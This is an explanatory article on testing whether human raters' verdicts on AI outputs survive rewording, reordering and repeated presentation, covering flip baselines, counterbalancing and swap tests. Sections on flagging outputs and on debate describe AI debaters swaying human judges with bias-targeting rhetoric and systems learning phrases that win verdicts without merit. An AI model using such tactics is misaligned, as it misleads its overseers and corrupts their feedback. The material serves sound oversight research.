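# How to test whether human raters' verdicts survive rewording, reordering and repeat presentation

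## What an audit of rater verdicts tests

An invariance audit tests whether raters' verdicts on AI outputs stay the same when the auditor changes something about an item's presentation that has no bearing on its merits. A rater is anyone whom a developer pays or asks to judge AI outputs. A verdict is one judgment by one rater on one occasion, which may be a choice between two outputs, a label or a score. The method comes from the psychology of decision making, where researchers have presented the same choice to people in different ways since at least the early 1970s.

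Developers use human verdicts both to train AI systems and to compare them. The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then ask raters to compare its answers, and use the verdicts to train a reward model, a second model that gives higher numerical scores to answers people would tend to prefer. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. People compare finished systems through much the same interface. On the public website Arena, for example, visitors see two models' answers side by side and pick one or declare a tie. AI judges now do a good deal of this work, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive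 advantage.

Many of these verdicts have no answer key. Lambert's example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different model. Unlike the question of who is president of the United States, the question of which poem is better has no right answer. Even on factual questions, a rater picks only the best of the answers shown, and all of them may be wrong. So a developer cannot score its raters against correct answers. Their habits still matter because, as Lambert notes, biases in the preference data, such as a weakness for flattery and long answers, pass easily into the finished model.

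### Same merits, same verdict

A laboratory might pay raters to choose between two AI answers to the same question because nobody there knows which is better. For example, a user asks whether to repair a ten-year-old refrigerator or buy a new one. Answer A argues for the repair, answer B for the new refrigerator, and both are sensible. The rater sees them side by side and picks one.

A form is one way of presenting an item, with a particular order, position for each answer, wording and occasion. The audit is based on the idea that two forms with the same merits should get the same verdict. A flip occurs when a rater's verdict on the same item changes between forms or occasions.

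The laboratory can change the form in four ways. It can swap the left and right answers, change the order of items so that the refrigerator question follows different questions, ask the same rater again on another occasion, or reword an answer while keeping its claims, evidence and reasoning the same.

Decision theorists have long called this principle invariance. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman require that different representations of the same choice problem yield the same preference. They treat two representations as the same problem if the decision maker, on reflection, would view them as alternative descriptions of it, so the rater's own judgment sets the standard. Our refrigerator rater would surely agree, if someone pointed it out, that moving answer A from left to right changes nothing about the advice. But she might well object that a reworded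 argument is clearer, or that it concedes something the original did not, and then the two versions are not equivalent by her own judgment.

People violate invariance even when the stakes are high. In one experiment that Tversky and Kahneman report, respondents chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. One group of 217 read the statistics as survival rates (of 100 people having surgery, 90 live through the post-operative period), and another group of 336 read the same statistics as mortality rates (10 die). In the survival group 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the mortality group. This difference shows an inconsistency regardless of which treatment was better. Experienced physicians were as susceptible to the change in wording as clinic patients.

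A rater can pass such an audit and still give bad verdicts. One who always picks the longer answer will pick it whether it appears on the left or the right, and will pick it again next week. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about criteria. A rater who reads "helpful" as "informative" can be perfectly consistent even though the laboratory meant something else. Invariance is a minimum condition for a good verdict, and an audit can only find raters or items that fail it. There are at least three views on what a laboratory should do about the failures.

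### Why a flip alone proves little

If the laboratory shows a rater the refrigerator item twice, with the positions swapped the second time, and she changes her verdict, the swap may not be the reason, because people also change their verdicts on identical items. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Nesterak's interview with the psychologist about his last book, Kahneman said that noise is a statistical phenomenon and that nobody can identify it in any particular judgment.

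How often should we expect a flip when nothing has changed? Say the rater prefers answer A, but not invariably: on 90% of occasions she picks A and on 10% she picks B, because she skims, or is tired, or weighs the cost of a new refrigerator differently that day. If the two occasions are independent, she can flip in two ways:

- A first and then B, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09;
- B first and then A, with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

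Together these make 0.18, so she flips on 18% of repeat pairs with nobody influencing her. In general, a rater who picks A with probability *p* flips with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for someone who always picks the same answer and rises to one half for someone equally likely to pick either. The baseline flip rate is the rate at which raters flip when the laboratory shows them an item again unchanged.

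Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, uses the same formula in reverse to estimate people's error rate from their repeated choices. If each person has a true preference and accidentally departs from it with probability *e*, the share of people who reverse their choice between two identical presentations is 2*e*(1 − *e*). In his worked example, 20% of people reverse, which gives *e* = 0.113.

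Real raters can be less consistent than that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like AI assistants to use stored facts about them, ten raters judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). In the other 32% they either switched sides or moved to "about the same". By the formula, raters who pick their favoured answer 80% of the time would also change 32% of their verdicts, since 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The sample was only ten people, and 75 comparisons leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Still, if a laboratory swapped the positions of the answers for the second session and found that 32% of verdicts changed, the figure would look damning but might reflect only the inconsistency raters show when nothing is swapped.

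Stronger first verdicts were also more likely to hold. Verdicts of "much better" held in 73.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". This difference is often lost in training. Lambert describes laboratories collecting verdicts on scales with several degrees of preference, then reducing them to a choice of one answer over the other.

The laboratory cannot skip the repeats and calculate the baseline from how its raters split, because the formula holds only for one rater with one fixed probability, and a split can arise in other ways. Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, constructs a case in which a person answers the same question twice in each of twenty blocks of trials and picks one option 60% of the time. The formula predicts reversals in 48% of the pairs, but the person never reverses within a block, because they hold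 one preference for the first eight blocks and the opposite one for the remaining twelve. Similarly, if 60% of a rater pool firmly favours repairing refrigerators and 40% firmly favours replacing them, the raters disagree with each other but none of them flips. For a mixed pool the expected baseline is 2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*V*, where *m* is the average probability of choosing A and *V* is the variance of that probability across raters. The laboratory can get *m* from the split, but it needs repeated verdicts to get *V*.

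The example also shows that the interval matters. Two showings within one block would have produced no flips, while one showing in the first block and another in the last would have produced a flip every time. An unchanged repeat therefore has to come after the same interval as the changed form it is compared with. The cleanest way to do this is to randomize the second showing, so that some raters see the refrigerator item exactly as before and others see it with the positions swapped, after the same interval. Only the flips in excess of the rate for unchanged repeats should be attributed to the swap. How small an excess a laboratory can detect depends on how many verdicts it can afford to collect.

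Without a comparison to identical repeats, even large differences between verdicts are hard to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, and selected pairs of prompts that differed only in surface wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same rater's scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in other technical terms. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such swings to the wording. They may be right, but raters in PluriHarms never saw an identical prompt twice, so nobody can tell how many of the swings would have happened anyway. In PRISM, another dataset they examined, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, though the wording was identical. They point out that most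 of the widely used RLHF datasets contain no repeated items, so a laboratory that wants a baseline will have to collect it.

### Scattered flips and flips that lean

Flips with no common direction are noise, while flips that run mostly one way are a directional shift, which suggests that something in the form is moving verdicts. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* illustrates the difference between noise and bias with a forensic example. A fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match one day and inconclusive another, with only the print to go on, is noisy. If the analyst changes the verdict after hearing what the ballistics evidence suggests, that is bias. Kahneman defines bias as average error, which presupposes a correct answer. Without an answer key, the laboratory can't measure bias in that sense, but it can measure a shift between forms.

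The audit counts flips from A to B separately from flips from B to A. If noise alone causes the flips, the two kinds should be equally common. Birnbaum's model implies this equality, and he uses it to test whether the model fits. In his example, 10 people in 100 switch each way. If 5 had switched one way and 20 the other, the test would have rejected the model. The difference between the two flip rates equals the change in A's share of verdicts from one form to the other, whether or not the two occasions are independent.

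Checking only whether total flips exceed the baseline can mislead. In the table, a rater has a given chance of choosing A in the first form and a possibly different chance in the second, and the two verdicts are assumed to be independent.

| Chance of A, first form | Chance of A, second form | A then B | B then A | All flips | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 9% | 18% | none |
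| 90% | 80% | 18% | 8% | 26% | 10 points toward B |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10 points toward A |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 40% | 50% | 30 points toward A |

When the second form pushes a rater further toward the answer she already prefers, she flips less often than the baseline of 18%, even though the form is influencing her. A rater who is evenly torn flips half the time whatever the second form does, so in the last row a shift of 30 points leaves the total unchanged. If a rewording wins over some raters and puts off as many others, the flips in the two directions balance, and the effect appears only as a rise in the total. An auditor therefore needs both the total and the direction of the flips, and has to count direction by the feature under test. Position bias, for example, is a tendency to choose whatever is in a given slot. If A stood on the left for half the items, this bias will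 look like noise to an auditor who counts flips toward A and toward B.

The clearest worked case involves an AI judge, a language model that compares edited videos, rather than human raters. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), the judge preferred the human editor's video over the AI system's 55.6% of the time when the human's came first and 20.2% of the time when it came second. Repeated runs in the same order were highly consistent, so there is little doubt that position caused the 35-point difference. Human raters' verdicts vary much more when the same comparison is repeated, and this case doesn't measure their position bias.

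The distinction matters for training because the two kinds of error have different effects when a laboratory pools many verdicts. Noise pulls the recorded share toward an even split. In Birnbaum's example, about 82% of people truly prefer A but only 75% choose it on any one occasion. The majority still favours the same option as long as people err less than half the time, and equally often in both directions. A directional shift can reverse the majority. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this distinction to the rater's state, such as strain after long exposure to distressing material. Averaging over many verdicts tends to remove the effects of state if they are independent and centred on a stable preference. An effect that persists and pushes verdicts the same way remains after averaging, even when raters work independently of one another.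 They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not shown that such shifts occur in real training data.

Some evidence suggests that noise and lean may occur together. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and that filtering out the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's classification for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that the inconsistency leans toward permissiveness. Part of the link may be an artefact of the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

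## Three views of what an audit is for

Suppose the laboratory swaps the two refrigerator answers and finds that its raters' verdicts change more than the baseline flip rate explains. Some researchers would tell it to randomise the positions and average over many raters, which would make the audit largely unnecessary. Others would want a pool report, which describes how sensitive a rater pool (the group of raters whose verdicts are used together) is on average. There is also a case for output flags, which mark individual AI outputs that received unreliable verdicts, though almost nobody has made that case for human raters.

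### Randomise and average

A rater who has just read a bad answer may judge the next one differently. This is a sequence effect, the influence of earlier items in a session on the verdict about a later one. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) offers three explanations for it. A good item may raise the rater's standard for the next one (contrast). A rater may start from her last score and adjust from there (anchoring). Or she may commit the gambler's fallacy, leaning toward "true" after answering "false" because she expects the two to come up about equally often. Contrast and the gambler's fallacy make consecutive verdicts differ more, while anchoring makes them more alike, and it can be hard to tell from the verdicts alone which mechanism is at work.

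Mathur and colleagues found sequence effects in several datasets and traced the resulting bias to how researchers order items. Researchers who buy judgments online usually shuffle the items once, when they create a batch, and then show every worker that same order. An item that follows a terrible answer for one worker therefore follows it for all of them. Drawing a separate random order for each worker fixes this, because sequence effects then act as independent noise and averages over several workers stay unbiased.

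Suppose raters score the refrigerator advice from 0 to 100, and one rater's score is *q* + *s* + *e*. Here *q* is the average score the pool would give if there were no sequence effect, *s* is the effect of whatever she read just before, and *e* is everything else, including her own taste. If all raters share an order, *s* is much the same for each of them, so the average of a thousand scores is still off by about *s*. If each rater has her own random order, *s* varies from rater to rater. Its average need not be zero, but it is about the same for every item, because each item is equally likely to follow any other. Comparisons between items are therefore fair, and the remaining error is random and halves each time the laboratory quadruples the number of raters.

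Position bias can be handled the same way. If the software randomly places answer A on the left or right for each rater, with equal probability, a preference for the left helps A about as often as it helps B. Nobody needs to know the bias's size, direction or cause, and randomizing takes almost no effort.

Mathur and colleagues don't discuss budgets, but an argument about them follows easily from their work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the usual assumption behind preference training: people have a fixed probability of preferring one answer to another, each verdict is a noisy sample from it, and enough samples recover it. On that assumption, a laboratory wants as many independent verdicts as it can get, and a second verdict from the same rater is a poor use of its budget.

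Suppose the laboratory can pay for 100 verdicts on the refrigerator item. If it asks 100 raters once each, the variance of A's share is *m*(1 − *m*)/100, where *m* is again the average probability of choosing A. If it asks 50 raters twice each, the variance is (*m*(1 − *m*) + *V*)/100, where *V* is the variance of that probability across raters. When raters differ little, the increase is small. But if 60% of the pool always choose the repair and 40% always choose the new refrigerator, *V* equals *m*(1 − *m*), and asking twice doubles the variance because the repeat verdicts add no information about A's share.

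Ghafouri and colleagues reject this position but describe its other arguments fairly. Its defenders can say that existing training pipelines work well, that minor inconsistencies average out at scale, and that repeated and reworded items cost too much to add to millions of comparisons. They can also say that where plain averaging fails, a better statistical model is enough, such as one with separate parameters for each rater and each item to account for erratic raters and items that are hard to judge.

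Randomising scatters the effects of order and position, but not the effect of a persuasive phrase, which stays in the answer wherever the answer is placed, or of a condition that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that workers may move between labelling distressing material and ranking answers for the same vendor, under the same incentives and monitoring, so strain from one task could affect the other. If the raters' states are correlated, the laboratory has fewer independent verdicts than it thinks, and averaging them does not remove a persistent shift in one direction.

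The harm from order effects also depends on what the verdicts are for. Mathur and colleagues expect that showing raters translations in the same order does little harm when researchers rank translation systems, because each system's score averages over many sentences that follow good and bad neighbours at random. The scores of single translations remain biased, which is a problem for anyone who trains an automatic metric on them. The same concern applies to reward models, which also learn from single comparisons.

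### Describe the pool

Ghafouri and colleagues think researchers average raters' verdicts too soon. RLHF assumes that a rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. A growing literature questions the third assumption, since disagreement may reflect real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues question the first two. If a rater has no preference, averaging verdicts cannot recover one, so they call measurement validity "logically prior to preference aggregation".

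The three views draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were so weakly related that they looked random. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic later argued that people often form a preference only when asked for one, which is why someone can choose A over B and then give B the higher score on a numerical scale.

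From this work Ghafouri and colleagues derive four types of response, which call for different treatment.

| Type | What lies behind the verdict | Typical sign | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | Verdicts on the same item vary widely over time, even where the content gives no ground for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
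| Constructed preference | A preference put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Verdicts change with wording or context | Improve the way it asks, and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the measuring process | Scores that suggest confusion about the task | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater's own values or tastes, sometimes not yet settled | Verdicts hold over time and across equivalent wordings | Train on it, and keep real differences between raters |

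In the refrigerator case, a rater with no interest in appliances might click on A to get through the session, which is a non-attitude. Another might think of waste on Monday and electricity bills on Thursday, and construct a different preference each day. A rater who thinks she is grading grammar produces an artifact. A rater who believes people should mend what they own, and chooses accordingly every time, has a genuine preference.

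Ghafouri and colleagues place the types on a spectrum of signal strength, so an unstable verdict can still be useful. They say a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and it can be reasonable to train on it. They object that the usual statistical models cannot distinguish her from a rater with no preference, or from one whose choices follow surface wording or presentation order, which a trained model should not learn. They respond to the proposal for better statistics in the same way, arguing that extra parameters in a noise model would blur the difference between a verdict that carries no information about values and one that carries information as long as the wording stays fixed, and that giving a rater less weight does not fix a badly worded question.

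Ghafouri and colleagues concede, though, that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap and that classifying a response takes judgment. They distinguish the two largely by content. A large swing in scores counts as a non-attitude when the item is a routine greeting, and as a constructed preference when it is an AI's neutral reply to a controversial question. A flip rate alone therefore can't sort verdicts into the four types. The paper also leaves open whether filtering or reweighting raters on this basis produces a better reward model, which is what a laboratory would most want to know before running the diagnosis.

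D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is survey research, because it elicits, filters and aggregates people's judgments. They argue that it is also content moderation, because the result determines which behaviours a system permits. They concentrate on whom developers choose as raters and what developers tell them. Developers tell raters in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out disagreements or collapse them into one answer. Judged as surveys, current pipelines fall short in what their questions measure, whom their raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers.

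D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude from a close reading of OpenAI's public reports, system cards and product documents since 2017 that developers disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate deployed systems properly. On this view, an audit is for readers outside the laboratory, and a pool report would meet part of the complaint. Good pollsters publish whom they asked, the wording of the questions and a margin of error. A developer could publish the same for its raters, along with how often they change their verdicts when shown the same item again and how much swapping the order of the options affects those verdicts.

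Annotation teams usually report how often their raters agree with one another, but Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that agreement is a poor substitute for testing reliability and validity. Their study, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draws on 132 publications and ten interviews with members of annotation teams. A measurement is reliable if someone can repeat it and get the same result, and valid if the result is correct. Raters can agree because they all misread an instruction in the same way. Harvey and colleagues also name five reasons for disagreement that look identical in the data but need different remedies: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. They add that agreement may mean little for judgments of preference. Two raters who disagree about refrigerators may both be reliable, and to find out, the laboratory has to check whether each rater's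 verdicts are consistent with her own.

The best-known forerunner of the pool report is the noise audit, which Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe in *Noise* (2021). An organisation has several of its professionals judge the same cases independently, then measures how much their answers vary. Like an invariance audit, a noise audit needs no correct answers, but it mainly compares people with one another. Variation between people is clearly a fault when insurance underwriters price the same risk, but much less clearly so when raters compare two poems about a goldfish.

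Researchers already write something like pool reports for AI judges. *JudgeSense* (2026) scores a judge by how often it returns the same decision when the instruction is reworded but the item stays the same. By design, a judge that gets every item wrong still gets a perfect score if its decisions are the same under both wordings. The tests in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) include paraphrased and reformatted answers, which should not affect the score the judge gives, and answers with their meaning inverted, which should change it. A report on human raters would also need items that should change the verdict, because a rater who always clicks the same button never changes verdict unless the laboratory swaps the order of the answers.

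### Flag the output

A pool report describes how raters respond to the outputs in the audit, but a system in training shifts toward whatever outputs raters chose. If a handful of ten thousand answers about refrigerators contain a phrase that leads nearly every rater to choose them, they barely affect the audit's average. In training, though, the reward model learns to score the phrase highly, and the system learns to use it. Verdicts like these, decided by a feature that sways the rater without bearing on the merits, are exploited verdicts. To stop them, the laboratory would have to find the particular outputs that win this way.

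The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, has worked out the argument behind debate, a proposed training method in which two AI agents argue opposite sides of a question and a human decides who won. Its researchers want to know what they must assume about the human for the method to be safe. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the human's answer to each question as partly random. Random errors do little harm if the method samples enough answers. Systematic errors require another assumption, and an obvious candidate is that humans are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions.

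The fraction of questions that humans judge wrongly could be measured on the questions people ordinarily meet or on those that trained debaters raise, and the two sets may have little in common. Trained debaters could concentrate on strange questions that humans nearly always get wrong. If judges go wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and the debaters make those questions fifty times as common, judges go wrong half the time without having become any worse at judging. A low average error rate on ordinary questions therefore does not make the method safe. Developers can at least observe which questions trained debaters raise, so an auditor can sample from those instead.

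UK AISI's own remedy tolerates bad verdicts instead of looking for them. It lets the debater attacking a claim overrule the human's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions, so the debater defending the claim can win only with an argument that holds up wherever those errors fall. A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. The reply was that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give better answers for comparison, if the developers know which distribution of questions to test.

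Human judges seem open to exploitation. In an experiment with detective stories, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetoric aimed at known biases moved judges toward the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. However, they instructed the AI debaters to argue this way and did not study whether a system would learn to do so in training, which the case for output flags depends on. They suggest giving judges checklists and explicit criteria. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Neither group proposes flagging individual outputs.

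The nearest working model comes from tests of AI systems. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in systems whose answers nobody can check directly. They wrote down rules that correct answers must obey, then searched for inputs on which a system broke one. In chess, for example, mirroring a position and exchanging the colours must leave the prospects of the player to move unchanged. Each violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, though not which. An engine far stronger than any human player was consistent nearly all the time, but in rare cases it gave equivalent positions very different evaluations. An algorithm that evolved positions to provoke contradictions found more of the severe ones than random sampling did. An average over ordinary positions would have largely hidden these failures. *JudgeSense*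 addresses a similar concern, that an AI judge can match human verdicts well overall and still change its verdict on individual items.

The proof does not work with human raters. Fluri and colleagues ran the chess engine in a deterministic mode, and they asked the language models identical questions several times to confirm that randomness explained only a small part of the strong contradictions. Human raters change their verdicts on identical questions much more often, and on a matter of taste neither of two conflicting verdicts has to be wrong. To learn whether one output sways raters, the laboratory would need many verdicts on that output in each form, plus repeats for a baseline. It would have to pay people for every verdict, whereas it can ask a model the same question thousands of times.

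The online essay *Can we trust the judge?* proposes avoiding that expense by adding a third AI system to a debate. The system would be trained on data from psychology experiments to estimate how likely each claim is to exploit a human bias. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system would either withhold the claim from the judge or show it with a warning and ask her to reconsider. Nobody has tested the idea in that form, and the essay acknowledges that a model trained on laboratory tasks might flag honest arguments and miss subtle manipulation.

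A limited search found no published argument for the more direct method, in which a laboratory asks human raters about a single output in several forms and flags it if their verdicts change. The case for flagging outputs this way is currently an extrapolation from work on debate and on AI systems.

### Four questions that divide the views

If sequence effects and position bias are independent across raters and fall equally on both answers, randomising the order is enough for anyone who only wants a fair average, and the audit adds little. Advocates of pool reports expect some bias to remain after randomising, because raters share conditions or because some raters have no preference to average. Those who would flag outputs see the danger in features of the answers themselves, which shuffling doesn't remove.

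A pool report requires asking raters about the same item more than once, since both the baseline flip rate and the test for non-attitudes come from repeated verdicts. Someone who only averages verdicts never needs to do this. Repetition risks carryover, where a rater's first verdict on an item influences the second. A rater who remembers choosing A may choose it again to be consistent, which makes the pool look more reliable than it is. If the laboratory waits until she has forgotten, her opinion may have changed.

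To test for constructed preferences, or for a phrase that wins verdicts, the laboratory needs paraphrases that leave the claims, evidence and reasoning unchanged, but it may not be able to trust that they do. Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand and still acknowledged that some might describe a different event. Paraphrasing an argument without making it stronger or weaker is even harder.

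A laboratory may not have the resources to test single outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues think a small subset of repeated items can provide useful information about a pool, because the laboratory combines flips across many items and raters. But a flag on a single output has to rest on the verdicts about that output alone, and the outputs that most need flagging may be so rare that a random sample misses them.

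## Order and position: is randomising enough?

Randomising order can replace an audit of order effects only if the laboratory can randomise everything whose order might matter and needs only averages. The first condition mostly holds, because software can vary the order of items, the positions of two answers shown side by side, and the order of questions when raters answer several about each item. Whether averages are enough depends on how the laboratory uses the verdicts.

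### Designs that spread order effects

The simplest design is the shuffling described earlier, which gives each rater a separate random order of items and places each answer on a random side. The software has to randomise again for every session. Li and Ding (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* that if a laboratory reuses one random order in every session, an item's average settles on a value that depends on that order.

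Counterbalancing puts each item in each position equally often, instead of leaving this to chance. With two answers, half the raters score A then B, and the other half score B then A. Let *a* and *b* be the scores the answers would get on their own, and *d* the change in either answer's score from being second, for example because raters tire. Reading A may also shift the next score by *s*<sub>A</sub>, and reading B by *s*<sub>B</sub>.

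| Raters | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | A: *a* | B: *b* + *d* + *s*<sub>A</sub> |
| B then A | B: *b* | A: *a* + *d* + *s*<sub>B</sub> |

Averaged over both groups, A's lead is (*a* − *b*) + (*s*<sub>B</sub> − *s*<sub>A</sub>)/2. The effect of going second cancels, but the sequence effects *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> cancel only if they are equal. If A is so good that it lowers the next score by 10 points, while B does not affect the next score, the design overstates A's lead by 5 points. The laboratory can check by comparing only the first scores, which no earlier answer has influenced, but this discards half the data.

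With more than two items, designers use a Latin square, a table in which each item appears once in every row and once in every column. Each row is the order for one rater. The obvious way to build one is to rotate the list: PQRS, QRSP, RSPQ, SPQR. Every item then takes every place once, but Q comes directly after P in three of the four rows and never directly after R or S. If P is a dreadful answer, Q benefits or suffers from it three times out of four. A Williams square fixes this:

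| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | P | Q | S | R |
| Rater 2 | Q | R | P | S |
| Rater 3 | R | S | Q | P |
| Rater 4 | S | P | R | Q |

Here too each item appears once in each position, and each also comes directly after every other item exactly once. Such a square exists for any even number of items, and designers usually combine two squares for an odd number. With 40 raters, each of the four rows would be used ten times, and ideally the software would randomly reassign the items to the letters for each group of four raters.

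Recent studies have compared the balanced plan with plain shuffling only for AI judges, and for them it gains little. Li and Ding simulated AI judges picking the best of six items. The Williams square raised the rate of correct picks by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points for a judge whose standards were different for the first item in a session, and made no difference for a judge without that first-item effect. The gain also shrinks as the list grows, because most of the unevenness is in the first position. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, varied the order in which AI judges saw the possible scores on a grading scale. In 10 of 12 comparisons, ten balanced orders and ten random ones agreed about equally well with human ratings. For the judges that benefited from varying the order, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten. A laboratory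 that finds the square awkward to program therefore loses little by drawing a separate random order for each rater.

### Which orders a laboratory may change

Shuffling is harmless only if the order does not affect the merits. The two refrigerator answers meet this condition, since each system wrote its answer without seeing the other and a rater can start with either. But order can matter in a debate. Suppose debater A argues for the repair, B argues for a new refrigerator, and A replies that B has ignored the cost of disposal. If the software showed the reply first, the rater would read an objection to a claim she had not yet seen. By Tversky and Kahneman's standard, a changed verdict would not be an error, because on reflection she would not accept the two orders as descriptions of the same debate.

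Some parts of a finished debate can be reordered. If both debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing the other's, the statements can go in either order. The laboratory can also move A's speeches from the left column to the right while keeping each speech in its place in time. But rearranging a transcript cannot show whether having the last word helps, because the debaters would have written different speeches if B had spoken last. The laboratory would have to run the debates again in that order. If it randomly chooses who speaks last in many debates, it can estimate the advantage of speaking last, but the estimate is for the debate procedure as a whole, including whatever the debaters do with the final turn.

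Conversations with chatbots raise the same problem. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four anonymous models at once, each in its own panel. The software randomised the order of the topics and which model appeared in which panel. The turns within each conversation kept their order because each depended on the one before. After all four models had answered the same opening message, participants chose their favourite reply before continuing. Later turns differed between panels, partly because of what the participant typed.

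It helps to ask whether the writer of one piece had the other in mind. An answer that begins "unlike the suggestion above" fails this test even if its writer only imagined the suggestion.

### The swap test

To measure position bias, the laboratory shows each pair of answers in both orders. In a study of 400 pairs, for example, the same rater sees each pair twice, far enough apart to limit carryover from the first judgement. Half the pairs appear first in one order and half in the other, so that a change of opinion over time is not mistaken for a preference for one position.

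| What the rater did | Pairs | Verdicts for first slot | Verdicts for second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same answer both times | 328 | 328 | 328 |
| Chose the first slot both times | 48 | 96 | 0 |
| Chose the second slot both times | 24 | 0 | 48 |
| Total | 400 | 424 | 376 |

Raters flipped on 72 pairs, or 18%. A rater who prefers one answer 90% of the time would flip that often even if nothing changed, so the total alone is no reason for suspicion. But the flips split 48 to 24, which is suspicious because we would expect about 36 each way without position bias. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no data, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum: (48 − 24)²/(48 + 24) = 8.0. If the slots did not matter, a value at least this large would turn up about once in 200 such audits.

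Moving an answer from the second slot to the first raises its share of verdicts by 24/400, or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Equivalently, raters chose the first slot in 53% of all verdicts. A report should make clear which figure it uses, since describing the result as 3 points above an even split can make the bias look half as large as describing it as a 6-point swing.

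McNemar's test treats the 400 pairs as independent, which is doubtful if a few raters judged most of them. Three raters who habitually click on the left could produce much of the excess, and the remedy would then be to talk to those three. Conversely, if half the raters favour the left and half the right, the flips cancel out and the test detects no bias, although every rater is biased. The laboratory should therefore count flips for each rater as well as for the pool.

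A laboratory that can't ask anyone twice can show A on the left to a random half of the raters and on the right to the other half, then compare A's share in the two halves. This measures the 6-point shift, though less precisely than asking each rater twice would with the same number of verdicts, and it cannot show how many raters would have changed their verdicts.

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) define three measures for the same problems in AI judges. Repetition stability is the share of a judge's repeated verdicts on an unchanged question that go to its most frequent choice, averaged over questions. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner after their order is swapped. Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the first slot, to +1, for one that always picks the second.

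The audit above has a position consistency of 328/400, or 0.82. Shi and colleagues' fairness formula weights the number of flips toward each slot by that slot's share of all flips. With *f* flips toward the first slot and *g* toward the second, the weighted difference is (*g*² − *f*²)/(*g* + *f*), which simplifies to *g* − *f*. Dividing by the number of pairs gives (24 − 48)/400 = −0.06. This is the same 6-point shift, with the minus sign indicating a shift toward the first slot.

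The consistency and fairness measures apply to people unchanged. Repetition stability needs more care because people remember their earlier answers, whereas Shi and colleagues could ask a model the same question three times and get three fresh answers. Showing each item twice, some time apart, is enough. For a choice between two answers, expected stability is 1 minus half the baseline flip rate, whether the judge answers twice or three times. A baseline flip rate of 18% corresponds to a stability of 0.91.

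This conversion shows why the same position consistency can mean different things for models and people. On one benchmark, Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, had a stability of 0.95 but a position consistency of only 0.70. It would have changed about 10% of its verdicts on unchanged pairs but changed 30% after a swap, so noise can't explain most of the flips. The ten people mentioned earlier changed 32% of their verdicts after three days and had a stability of only about 0.84. For them, a position consistency of 0.70 would be no evidence of bias.

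### Adding an order term

A swap test measures the position effect, and a statistical model can correct for it. The Bradley-Terry model (1952) gives each competitor a score *s* and makes the log-odds that *i* beats *j* equal to *s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub>. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with an order term *b* for each AI judge, so the log-odds become *s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub> + *b* if *i* comes first and *s*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>j</sub> − *b* if it comes second.

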